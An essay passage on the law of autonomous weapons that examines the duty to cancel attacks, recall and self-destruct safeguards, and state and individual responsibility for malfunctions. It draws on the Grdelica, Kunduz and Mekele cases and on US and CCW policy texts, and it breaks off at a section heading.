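Circumstances are about 350 times as likely to change before the munition strikes as before the shell does. The lack of a recall therefore matters a great deal for the munition, though hardly at all for the shell.

Flight time alone doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons, though. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At an airliner's speed, it would take about four hours to fly that far, longer than the munition's search. But a cruise missile normally flies to a place its users have already chosen. If that place is an airfield, its status is unlikely to change in four hours, and the planners can study its surroundings. At 0.1% an hour, the risk over the whole flight would be only 0.4%. The searching munition is riskier because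 its users can't study the scene in advance, since they don't know which truck it will find or who will be standing next to it.

With this answer, a weaker version of the argument still holds. Being unable to recall a weapon is dangerous when the mission is long and conditions in the area change quickly, and an attacker can control the mission's length and location. A weapon without a communications link that searches an empty sea for ten minutes is more like a shell than like a munition over a town.

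Jensen holds autonomous weapons to a standard that missiles need not meet, and doesn't explain why. He accepts that nobody can cancel a missile attack after launch, and says that the duty to reconsider lasts until launch. But he also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they gather themselves or receive from outside. The difference in time and knowledge would explain this, but that explanation would be hard to reconcile with his view that the law is neutral about technology.

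### What the ICRC asks for

The ICRC doesn't go as far as the fourth step. It relies on the duty to choose means that spare civilians, which may require an attacker to prefer a weapon that leaves time to intervene. This supports the second step only indirectly. If an army has munitions both with and without a link, and either would work, launching the one without a link over a village is probably unlawful. If the enemy's jamming would stop the linked munition, or the army has none, comparing the two no longer settles whether the launch is lawful.

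It also calls on designers to ensure that users can monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. Where this is impossible, the weapon must have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup, so that it stops functioning as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. The ICRC kept this alternative in its March 2026 edition, which proposes a treaty requiring human supervision and timely deactivation "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization".

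A self-destruct timer is a practical fallback, but it doesn't satisfy Article 57(2)(b). If a bus arrives at two o'clock, a timer that destroys the munition at three won't protect it. The timer limits how long the attacker is unable to cancel, so its benefit depends on how short the designers make that period.

### Tight limits and machine-made aborts

Schmitt and Thurnher list the duty to cancel but make no separate argument about recall. Their position follows from their view that humans can make the legal judgements earlier, when they program the weapon and when they send it into a particular area. The humans translate those judgements into "shut-down criteria", such as a maximum expected civilian harm. When the weapon reaches one of these criteria, it disengages or asks an operator for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher expect later weapons to let operators change the settings during a mission,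 for example after a report of displaced civilians.

They don't treat this as permission to launch a weapon and then ignore it. They say a weapon that can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers must be able to stay inside an area without civilians and, "arguably", to stop after a set time, since few areas stay free of civilians. They also accept that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it runs without new human input. For underwater weapons and places with heavy jamming, they say commanders should recognise that launch is probably their last chance to use their judgement.

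On this view, the third step of the argument is false, because the weapon can cancel its own attack. Jensen's phrase about evidence the weapon gathers itself suggests the same, though he leaves it unclear whether a weapon that can respond only to its own sensors would be enough. Such an abort works without a link to an operator and can happen in a fraction of a second, much faster than an operator could react.

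A machine can abort only for reasons its programmers listed and its sensors can detect. If enemy soldiers load captured villagers into a covered military truck, the truck looks the same from outside. A scout or a phone call could reveal the villagers, but the weapon would need a communications link to receive that information. According to the ICRC, the duty to cancel shows that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, and shut-down criteria are such instructions. That seems right wherever useful information could arrive during the attack and people could act on it.

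Aborts decided by the weapon's own software are also least useful when the weapon is malfunctioning. If the software has classified a bus as a troop carrier, it will also calculate that the attack harms no civilians, so none of the criteria for aborting will be met. A separate check, such as a list of protected coordinates, would be more useful because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

When a weapon cannot be recalled, the commander has to judge how short its mission must be to compensate. If each hour brings a 2% chance of a change that would require cancelling or suspending the attack, a commander who accepts a 1% risk can allow about half an hour. In a town where the chance is 20% an hour, the same commander can allow only about three minutes, which is hardly enough for a search.

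### The second missile at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft fired a guided missile at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train moved onto the bridge while the missile was in flight, and the missile hit the train. The crew circled back and fired a second missile at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died.

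NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the train came into view less than a second before the first impact. A critic who analysed the cockpit video argued that NATO had shown it at too high a speed. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded in 2000 that, even on the critic's estimate, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. Five days after Grdelica, the officer who steered a missile away from a Serbian church needed about nine seconds. The first strike is therefore hard to call a breach of the duty to cancel, since the train may not have become apparent in time for anyone to act.

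The second missile differs from the first because the crew knew by then that they had hit a train. Clark explained that they still believed they had to complete their mission and aimed at the far end of the bridge, but that smoke and cloud kept them from seeing that the train had slid forward. The committee members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless but agreed not to recommend a criminal investigation. Amnesty International argued that the crew should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely casualties.

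Amnesty's test is close to the wording of the treaty, which doesn't require recklessness. The bridge was still a military objective, so the question was whether the expected harm had become excessive. The smoke weakened the crew's case, since they could no longer see where the passengers were. Unless troops were about to cross, the crew could have suspended the attack and returned later, because the bridge would still be there.

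An autonomous weapon programmed with two aim points would have fired the second missile without anyone reconsidering. Designers could make such a weapon pause after each strike until an operator confirms the next one. The pause would give the enemy time to respond, which matters much more with a moving convoy than with a bridge.

### The calls from Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for another building, which the Taliban reportedly held. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates days before, but the aircraft had taken off ahead of schedule, without the list of protected sites.

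According to the US military's investigation, the crew told headquarters about a minute before firing that they were about to attack, and gave coordinates that matched the hospital's, but nobody at headquarters noticed the match. The firing began at 2:08. MSF's call reached an American officer at Bagram air base at 2:20, but headquarters didn't realize the mistake until 2:37, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing. According to MSF, the attack lasted about an hour.

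According to the American timings, the warning came 12 minutes into the attack, and the people who received it needed another 17 minutes to understand it. Headquarters lacked a quick way to match a caller who said "you are bombing our hospital" to a particular aircraft. The crew could have stopped within seconds of an order, so a faster radio or a better stop button would have changed very little.

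The case also shows why it matters who a fact must be apparent to. If only the crew's knowledge counts, the duty to cancel may never have arisen during the attack, whereas if a report to headquarters counts, it arose no later than 2:20, and arguably before the first shot. The second reading protects civilians better and puts the duty on the people who had the information. It must still allow time for checking, because an enemy could phone in false warnings. Officers could suspend the attack while they check, which would have caused little military disadvantage at Kunduz, where investigators found that nobody was firing from the hospital.

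Someone supervising autonomous weapons would need a live map of every weapon and protected site, and the authority to pause a weapon as soon as a credible warning comes in. The Kunduz strike also lends some support to automatic aborts. A weapon programmed not to fire at coordinates on a no-strike list might have spared the hospital, if someone had loaded the list and the weapon had accurate coordinates for its aim point.

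### After someone notices a malfunction

A malfunction triggers the duty in Article 57(2)(b) when it becomes apparent from the fault that the weapon, or another one, is going to attack an unlawful target or cause excessive harm. The operator must then stop the strike in progress, if still possible, and must not let the weapon begin another until someone has found the cause or ruled out a repetition. Other malfunctions don't trigger the duty. For example, an operator need not cancel an attack just because a munition with a broken camera has fallen in an empty field.

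The other weapons of the same type are a harder problem, because they may not have done anything wrong yet. In the valley, let the commander believe at launch that there is a 2% chance of a shared software fault. With the fault, each munition has a 50% chance of attacking a wrong object. Without it, the chance is 1%. The first munition to strike then hits a farm truck. The chance that the fault exists is now:

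(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

If a wrong attack harms three civilians on average, the outlook for the eleven munitions still in the air has changed completely.

| | At launch | After one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shared fault | 2% | 51% |
| Chance that the next munition attacks a wrong object | 2% | 26% |
| Expected civilian harm from the other eleven | 0.65 | 8.5 |

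An attack that was proportionate at launch may therefore be excessive a minute later, even though nothing in the valley has changed. A commander who knows that the munitions share software can't claim that this isn't apparent. Earlier successes make a shared fault less likely. If three munitions had already hit the right trucks, the chance of a shared fault after the wrong attack would be about 12% instead of 51%.

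The law doesn't specify what probability of error triggers the duty, but suspension suits this kind of uncertainty. The commander can order the remaining eleven munitions to hold fire while someone examines the images from the first. If the farm truck was carrying a long pipe that looked like a gun barrel, the commander might resume the attack where there are no farms. If nobody can explain the mistake, the commander should cancel the attack.

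A missile-defence crew whose battery has misidentified an aircraft may not have to suspend all of the battery's engagements. The duty applies only to attacks that would be unlawful, and intercepting a real missile heading for a city is normally lawful.

If nobody can communicate with the eleven munitions, the commander cannot cancel their attacks. The commander still has a duty to do everything feasible, which rules out launching any more munitions and includes less direct measures, such as having nearby troops close the road to civilian traffic or an air-defence unit shoot the munitions down over open ground.

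## Steps after an unintended attack, and who is responsible

Once the last munition has exploded, landed or disappeared, the army still has to find its weapons, help the people they hurt and decide whether to use that type again. A court may later examine how well it did so. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004), which decided claims from the two countries' war of 1998–2000, held Eritrea liable for bombs that hit a school and the homes around it. The Commission was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit them, but it faulted Eritrea for taking too little care during the attack and failing to prevent a recurrence.

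### Finding the weapons and helping the injured

The crew starts by accounting for every weapon it launched. Suppose it launched twelve loitering munitions, saw nine explode and recovered two at base. The twelfth may have exploded out of sight, but it may also be lying in a field with a live warhead. If it flew at 100 kilometres an hour and had 40 minutes of battery left at the last contact, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 14,000 square kilometres. With five minutes left, the circle shrinks to about 220 square kilometres. Frequent position reports therefore make the search much easier, and radio silence can make it nearly hopeless. The crew may also search for a dud that doesn't exist, because two munitions that hit the same truck can look like one explosion.

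Protocol V to the CCW, a 2003 treaty on explosives left behind by wars, is part of the legal basis. Its Article 4, printed in the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), requires parties to record and keep information on the explosive ordnance they use, "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After active hostilities, they must share it with whoever controls the area, although the text published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, makes this subject to their "legitimate security interests". These requirements are meant to help with clearance and warning, so an army could comply by recording where its munitions fell, without keeping anything that explains why one of them struck an unintended target.

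Disposal specialists then make the unexploded munitions safe. Protocol V requires parties to clear explosive remnants and protect civilians from them, as Maresca explains in the ICRC's journal, but the duty to clear applies after active hostilities and in territory the party controls. A retreating army may be unable to clear anything. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted this for minefields, finding it understandable that troops driven from their positions may leave their mines behind. Clearance can also destroy evidence, because specialists often blow up a dud where it lies. They should photograph it first and, if it is safe, remove its memory.

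Additional Protocol I requires parties to give the wounded, including civilians and enemies, medical care as fully and quickly as practicable. After an accident with an autonomous weapon, a munition that is still searching for trucks may attack an ambulance, so the crew's warning about munitions still in the air must reach rescuers too. If the victims are far behind enemy lines, the army may be able to do little more than give their location to a relief organisation or to the other side.

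The crew must also warn civilians and nearby forces. This follows from the duty of constant care, and Article 5 of Protocol V covers other precautions for civilians, according to GICHD's *CCW Protocol V* (2008), a guide from a mine-clearance centre in Geneva. A useful warning describes the munition and the area where it may lie, and tells people not to touch it. A warning that covers 14,000 square kilometres is too broad to be useful. Commanders may delay a warning because it reveals that the weapon failed, and a child may find the munition in the meantime.

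In practice these four jobs overlap. A wounded person should not have to wait while the crew finishes counting.

### Saving the evidence

Humanitarian law has no detailed rule on keeping a weapon's software logs. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* state that the law on investigations in armed conflict lacks detail and that states' practice varies. The 16 guidelines cover the process from the first recording of information to the structure of the investigating body. They are only guidance, so an army that ignores them does not automatically break the law.

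A loitering munition destroys its own log when it attacks. Before launch, the crew can save the software version, target profile, boundary and settings on the ground, along with the name of whoever authorised the mission. These records show what the munition was supposed to do, but investigators also need its last images and the scores its software gave them to learn what it did. A compressed image of 200 kilobytes takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link of one megabit per second. Even a munition that normally keeps radio silence could send one just before impact, when giving away its position no longer matters much, though jamming could block the transmission.

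The evidence may also be split between enemies. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukraine had computers from Russian drones, but only Russia could have supplied the orders that the operators received. A self-destruct device makes evidence harder to recover, because the explosion that protects farmers from a dud also destroys the weapon's memory.

Armies can also lose evidence during routine work, when technicians preparing the surviving munitions for the next mission load new software and overwrite the old logs. Someone with authority should lock and copy the data from every weapon in the group within hours. This includes weapons that worked properly, because investigators will need their data for comparison.

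### Suspending, repairing and retesting

A hold-fire order may last only minutes, but a formal suspension has to last until investigators understand the fault. Although no treaty article mentions suspending a type of weapon, the duty to do so follows from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians and from the requirement to choose means of attack that spare them. An army can hardly meet that requirement with a weapon that has just attacked a bus for unknown reasons. A suspension that covers only one model can easily be too narrow, because the faulty recognition software may also run on drones with different names. The army therefore needs a list of which software each weapon carries.

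Investigators then try to reproduce the fault. They may stop too early if they find that an operator pressed the wrong button, as the US Navy's investigators may have done after the towboat capsized. The unit that launched the weapon and the company that built it have reasons to prefer certain answers, so neither should run the investigation, although investigators will need their help to read the data.

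Finding the cause also makes the repair much easier to test. Suppose the weapon makes one wrong attack in 500 flights and nobody knows why. Engineers would need about 1,500 clean flights after a repair, because an unrepaired weapon would still have about a 5% chance of such a run:

0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05

Now suppose they discover that wet snow on the lens causes the error, and that in wet snow the old software errs in one flight out of four. Eleven clean flights in those conditions are then enough:

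0.75^11 ≈ 0.04

As after any update, the engineers must also repeat their older trials, and the repair may require a new legal review.

Someone who isn't responsible for the weapon's budget or for upcoming offensives should decide whether it returns to service. That person can approve a limited return, for example only in dry weather. If nobody has found the cause of the unintended attack, the weapon should stay out of places where a repeat could kill civilians, although an army under heavy attack will be tempted to treat an unexplained accident as a one-off.

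### The bombing of Mekele

On 5 June 1998, Eritrea and Ethiopia bombed each other's airports. Eritrea sent four jets, one at a time, to the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Each had one pilot and reportedly a computer that timed the bombs' release after the pilot lined up the target and pressed a switch. The first jet only strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At around five o'clock, the third dropped its bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport.

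Eritrea called this an accident and denied that the fourth jet had hit the same neighbourhood an hour later. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the jet had, based on video, hospital records, a Reuters report and witnesses, one of whom saw the first bombing and was injured in the second. Ethiopia put the toll at 53 dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

Ethiopia argued that two aircraft could hardly make the same mistake by chance, so Eritrea must have targeted the neighbourhood. If each jet had a one in 100 chance of hitting it by mistake, and the errors were independent, the chance of both hitting it would be one in 10,000. But the Commission thought the errors might be linked. Inexperienced staff could have loaded the same wrong data into both jets' computers, or the fourth pilot could have aimed at the smoke from the third jet's bombs. If the first error made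 the second almost certain, the chance of both would be close to one in 100. Eritrea also had strong reasons to use its few aircraft against the airport, and little reason to start trading attacks on civilians with a stronger air force.

The Commission held Eritrea liable anyway, using Article 57 as the standard. It accepted the choice of target and weapon, and the use of inexperienced crews, since Eritrea had few others. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their intended targets, and the Commission took this as a clear sign of "a lack of essential care". Eritrea's failure to act afterwards made this worse. The deputy commander of its air force asked the third pilot what had happened, and the pilot said he had hit his target. The deputy commander did not question the fourth pilot or have either aircraft's computer inspected. Eritrea showed no evidence of changes in training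 or doctrine and refused to identify the pilots.

The Commission never established why the bombs fell on Ayder or which precaution Eritrea had skipped. It inferred a lack of care partly from the result. That is risky because there were only three bombing runs and the Commission had just excused the crews' inexperience, though inexperience alone hardly explains missing by kilometres. The Commission also drew adverse inferences because Eritrea held or could have obtained all the critical information and did not produce it. This means it assumed the missing evidence would have hurt Eritrea's case. The poor investigation therefore made the lack of care worse and helped to prove it, but was not a separate breach.

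The jets had pilots, and the ruling binds only the two countries. Still, a state that uses autonomous weapons will usually hold nearly all the evidence about them, as Eritrea did. Refusing to hand over a log is different from being unable to because an explosion destroyed it. But a tribunal might ask why the weapon stored the only copy next to the warhead.

Compensation took much longer. The Commission delivered its final awards on 17 August 2009, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* page, more than eleven years after the bombing. MyJoyOnline reported that the ruling set a monetary value on the damage from the school bombing.

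### When a malfunction breaches the duty of precaution

The usual standard in military manuals and court decisions is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. For a malfunction, the judgment depends mostly on what the armed forces knew or could have found out.

Suppose a munition hits a farmhouse because a chip that passed every test failed after 200 hours of vibration, in a way no engineer had seen before. If the army tested the munition properly and limited its mission, it probably did not breach Article 57, because nobody could feasibly have guarded against this defect. Pacholska (2022) writes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, an event that excuses a state for what would otherwise be a breach. She distinguishes this from a design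 failure that the state overlooked, which could make the state responsible under Article 36.

A state would have difficulty pleading force majeure after an unintended attack by an autonomous weapon. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission require that the event make compliance "materially impossible", and a state that assumed the risk cannot rely on the defence. Electronics are known to fail sometimes, so a state that launches such a munition near farms has arguably accepted that risk. Its stronger argument would be that it took every feasible precaution and therefore broke no duty.

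Responsibility is much easier to judge when the defect was already known. If engineers have reported that the munition attacks white vans at dusk, and the army launches it at dusk over a road full of white vans, the army has failed to take an obvious precaution. If the report never reached the lieutenant who launched the munition, the lieutenant may have acted reasonably, but the army as a whole did not, because its high command must turn such reports into instructions. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility by keeping its officers ignorant. A known defect that only makes the munition miss tanks is a military problem and does not raise the same question of responsibility.

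After a first accident, an army can no longer call the same defect unforeseeable, even if that accident breached no rule. How much it should have done to prevent a second depends on how long it had. The hour between the two strikes on Ayder was probably too short to inspect a computer, though perhaps long enough to check the coordinates of the next flight. A week is enough to suspend a weapon and warn other units. A second accident doesn't prove neglect if it had a different cause, or if the army tried to prevent a repetition and failed, as the Americans did with Patriot's standby order in 2003.

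The worst pattern is repeated accidents with the same explanation. Pacholska cites UN experts who reported in 2021 that investigators for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen often attributed civilian losses to "technical error", and that the coalition did not appear to change its procedures. Each error may have been genuine, but an army that knows about such errors and changes nothing is choosing to accept more of them.

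Enemies and other machines make it harder to judge what is foreseeable. International lawyers have analysed three hypothetical accidents involving armed underwater drones that a state leaves at sea to defend itself. In one, the drones mistake passing warships for attackers and sink them, and the state's responsibility depends mainly on how well it tested the drones. In another, an enemy corrupts the training data, and the drones fire on a cruise ship. If the enemy did this before the state tested the drones, good tests should probably have exposed it. If the tampering came later and the state had sound security, the state has a better defence, and the saboteur may share responsibility for consequences it could foresee.

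In the third accident, one state's drones use sonar and another's respond with jamming. The first group then fires warning shots, and the second fires missiles. Ten years ago, both states might have said that nobody could have expected such an encounter. As more navies use such drones, a state that has never tested its own against another machine will find that harder to argue. In peacetime, these accidents would also raise the question of when a state may use force at all, where the standard of care is less settled.

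### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easier to establish than breach, because the conduct of soldiers counts as the state's own even when they exceed their orders. Pacholska argues that this covers autonomous weapons because a commander decides to use them. The rules on state responsibility don't themselves require intent, so whether a mistake excuses the state depends on the rule of humanitarian law it may have broken.

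Lawyers disagree about whether attacking civilians by mistake breaches the rule of distinction. Some think the rule is objective, so an attack on civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. They point out that the treaty includes "wilfully" in its description of the grave breach of attacking civilians, but not in the basic rule. Others think an army "directs" an attack at civilians only if it means to hit them, so an honest and reasonable mistake is no breach.

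Pacholska finds more support for the second view, though she calls that support modest. In a separate 2005 award, the Claims Commission looked for signs that Eritrea had intended to shell civilians, and in 2017 the English High Court described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks, though this remark may not have been essential to its decision. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Payments that states make to victims without admitting liability do not help settle the question. Some lawyers treat them as a sign that honest mistakes are lawful, but the United States paid victims of the Kunduz hospital attack in the same way, and many lawyers consider that attack an obvious violation.

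The dispute has limited practical effect, because a careless mistake usually breaches the duty of precaution on either view. In the clearest example, Mekele, the Commission found no intent but still imposed liability. The two views give different results only when the army took every feasible precaution and civilians died anyway.

Pacholska illustrates this with a base near a front line. At night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base carrying machetes, and its defensive gun identifies them as a threat. They don't respond to lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries, who wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and then authorises the gun to fire. Pacholska finds no breach in this case, assuming that no other precaution was feasible. In the other, the gun fires without separate confirmation, and she finds breaches of both precaution and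 distinction.

The villagers die in both versions, so the sentries' check does not help them. The different legal results make sense if the law judges the care taken instead of the outcome, since sentries might have recognised villagers on another night. But this difference could also encourage armies to add a person who approves whatever the gun selects. A check should count as a precaution only if it has a realistic chance of catching a mistake.

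States can also breach their obligations before a weapon is used. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Boutin (2021) argues that states have duties of diligence when they develop or buy a weapon, including a duty to verify that it can comply with the law. A state is responsible for breaching these duties even if no damage results. Lawyers therefore have a reason to examine how a state bought a weapon, even when nobody can reconstruct what the weapon did during the attack.

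### Why war crimes usually require intent or knowledge

A state can be liable even when no individual has committed a crime. The main war crime at issue is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must generally mean to cause a consequence or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An operator who launches a munition with a 2% chance of attacking the wrong truck neither wants nor expects that result. Boutin adds that operators may have so little real control over a complex weapon that courts could find it very difficult to convict them. But an operator who launches knowing that every truck in the valley belongs to refugees has the required intent and cannot use the software's role as a defense.

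Some lawyers would accept a lower standard. Boutin cites Marta Bo's argument that, under the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's approach, operators who foresee and accept a risk of attacking civilians could be guilty. This standard would cover a commander who sends a barely tested weapon into a village. It needs limits because almost every attack carries some risk, so a court would have to decide whether the commander knew of the risk and whether it was justified.

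Repetition makes the line harder to draw. If an army launches 300 of these munitions, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 99.8%, so its commander practically knows that one will happen. Yet the same is true of any army that fires thousands of shells, and few people would call every such campaign a war crime. The attacks are still directed at military trucks, but that argument becomes less convincing as the error rate rises, because a commander who doesn't care whether most of the trucks are civilian is no longer really aiming at military ones.

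An honest mistake is also a better defence for individuals than for states. The Court's statute excludes criminal responsibility if a mistake of fact removes the mental element of the crime, and even a foolish mistake can do that when the crime requires intent. So if an operator honestly misreads a clear warning on the screen, the state may be liable for the deaths even though the operator is not a war criminal. The operator's army could still punish the negligence under military law.

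### Commanders and developers

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. According to Boutin, the superior must have had effective control over the subordinates and known of their acts. The International Criminal Court can also hold military commanders liable if they should have known. Under either standard, someone else must have committed a crime. A weapon can't commit one, and if its operator acted by mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

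Boutin reports arguments for extending the doctrine of command responsibility to commanders who fail to set proper limits on a weapon or who don't try to learn how it performs. This would treat the weapon as a kind of subordinate, which seems strained. It is simpler to ask whether the commander's own decision to launch was criminal, which depends on intent, knowledge and perhaps recklessness.

The doctrine of command responsibility is more useful when someone disguises a crime as a malfunction. Suppose an operator deliberately loads a target profile that fits civilian buses and reports each strike as a malfunction. A commander who receives three such reports and never checks the profile could be liable for failing to prevent a fourth strike. The logs are essential in such cases because a deliberate attack and a software error may look the same from the outside.

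A developer who intentionally programs a weapon to break the law can also be criminally liable. But most accidents result from a mix of design choices, human errors and circumstances in the field. Boutin thinks prosecuting programmers for these accidents would probably be scapegoating, since they work far from the battlefield and long before the attack. She prefers civil liability under domestic law, which can require a company to pay damages for poor work without proof that anyone committed a crime. Victims would have to sue a foreign arms company whose designs may be secret, so the remedy may be worth little in practice.

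### Is there a responsibility gap?

Those who see a gap in responsibility argue that each person involved can have a good defence. The operator may not have intended the attack, the commander may have been unable to foresee it, and the developer may not have known where the weapon would go. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and Human Rights Watch have both made versions of this argument. On this view, compensation from a defence ministry can't replace a criminal trial, because a trial identifies a person who did wrong and the threat of prosecution makes soldiers careful.

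Pacholska replies that state responsibility closes the gap, because the commander who authorises a weapon remains responsible for using it lawfully. She notes that Human Rights Watch itself accepted that responsibility could be assigned to the state "relatively easily". The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The critics are largely right that criminal convictions will be rare, but a state still cannot escape liability by saying that a machine chose the target, as Pacholska argues.

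She is less convincing about weapons that can change their own rules of operation. A state can be held responsible without anyone being punished, as when the Claims Commission held Eritrea liable without learning the pilots' names. Yet she worries that holding the state responsible through a commander would force that commander to face disciplinary or criminal charges, even after a properly tested weapon malfunctioned.

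Pacholska suggests treating such weapons as agents of the state, so that their conduct would count as the state's own. She acknowledges that nobody has used this approach in practice. It relies on an International Court of Justice definition of an agent as "any person" through whom an organisation acts, and that wording fits a drone poorly. It would also solve only the problem of attribution. A tribunal would still have to decide whether the attack breached a rule, and it is hard to say what would count as a reasonable mistake by a machine.

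Existing law still leaves a gap for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, the victims have no legal right to compensation from the state. Pacholska points out that this was already true of human mistakes. But autonomous weapons could make such cases more common if they replace human errors, some of which are careless, with software errors that no one could have predicted. Even when a state is legally liable, victims need a tribunal that can hear their case, and few tribunals have had the Claims Commission's power to do so.

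Strict liability would require payment for the harm, whether or not anyone was at fault. Boutin considers it well suited to technical malfunctions, and it would encourage states to test their weapons properly, but applying it to states would need a new treaty. Space law provides a precedent, since a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object causes to another state. Strict liability is harder to apply in war, because attackers also cause civilian harm that the law permits. States now often have an incentive to call civilian deaths a technical error, but if they had to pay only for malfunctions, they would have a reason to claim that the weapon had worked correctly and that the deaths were lawful incidental harm.

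## Which safeguards states require and which they dispute

Apart from older rules on mines and torpedoes, no treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to have a stop command, a self-destruct timer or a limit on how long it may search. Some states have written such safeguards into their own military policies. Government experts worked on a common text under the CCW from 2024 until they finished it in September 2026.

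### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its glossary defines minimising as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This qualification is sensible, because a weapon could reach the lowest possible risk only by never attacking anything, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Amended Protocol II, by contrast, sets numerical limits for scattered anti-personnel mines.

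The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, the directive's most important safeguard requires it to end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. This works well when the drone's time runs out before it finds a target, but it doesn't help when false satellite signals make the drone calculate that it is still inside its limits. The directive also doesn't specify what the weapon should do after ending the engagement, which matters most for a loitering munition over a town.

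The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a supervisor. It defines operator-supervised weapons as those whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. Developers have a reason to include supervision, because some supervised defences are exempt from the senior review. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes close to requiring a stop device, but it covers only AI and does not specify whether a person or the system itself must stop the weapon.

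Displays must show the system's status, which actions the operator has to perform, and which the system will perform by itself. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion about modes that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 shootdown.

Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for any new operating states, such as a new mode. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need retesting. This rule suits a weapon that becomes dangerous when someone switches it from standby to ready. However, it covers changes to the system, and in 2003 the Patriot commanders apparently changed only how their crews used the system.

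Most autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Their checks include whether the weapon will stop or request human input when it can't stay within its limits, whether its design accounts for risks to non-targets, and whether programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A new version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved version's.

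The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The rule that a weapon must stop or request operator input still applies, but the three officials no longer have to check that the weapon will do so. This is a serious weakness because urgent need is most likely in a war, when testers are also least familiar with the enemy's newest jamming and decoys.

The directive excludes mines and unarmed platforms, so it probably didn't cover the Navy drone boat that capsized a towboat in June 2025, although the Navy later armed boats of the same kind.

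The 2023 directive may no longer be current. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the June 2026 presidential memorandum requires the directive to be reviewed yearly and updated within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. At present, a human initiates them. Operators would then be able to veto actions instead of having to approve them, so preventing harm would depend far more on their noticing a fault in time. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

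### The experts' draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was the working draft of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The version of 18 December 2025 recorded only provisional agreement, since nothing was final until the whole text was. To ensure human judgement and control, it said that states should, among other measures:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
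- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
- ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft went further than the American directive by mentioning the number of engagements. Its rule on changing the mission was less precise, because states could disagree about what counts as a significant change. A drone probably changes its mission significantly if it moves on to the next valley after finding no targets, but probably not if it flies around a storm. States could argue either way about a drone that switches from tanks to the fuel trucks beside them.

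The words "and/or" in the third measure let a state use either safeguard or both. A drone with a self-destruct timer but no radio link would comply, although nobody could call it back, and so would a drone with a stop command but no timer, at least until the enemy jammed the link. Arguably, a jammed drone fails the test because it cannot be deactivated in time. The ICRC's own proposal is clearer, since it treats a mechanism such as the timer as the fallback where timely deactivation is impossible.

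The draft used stronger language about incidents. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report them and to take appropriate action. But this covered only incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. It would probably have excluded the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, as well as near misses, even though investigating a near miss can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

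### What survived in the final report

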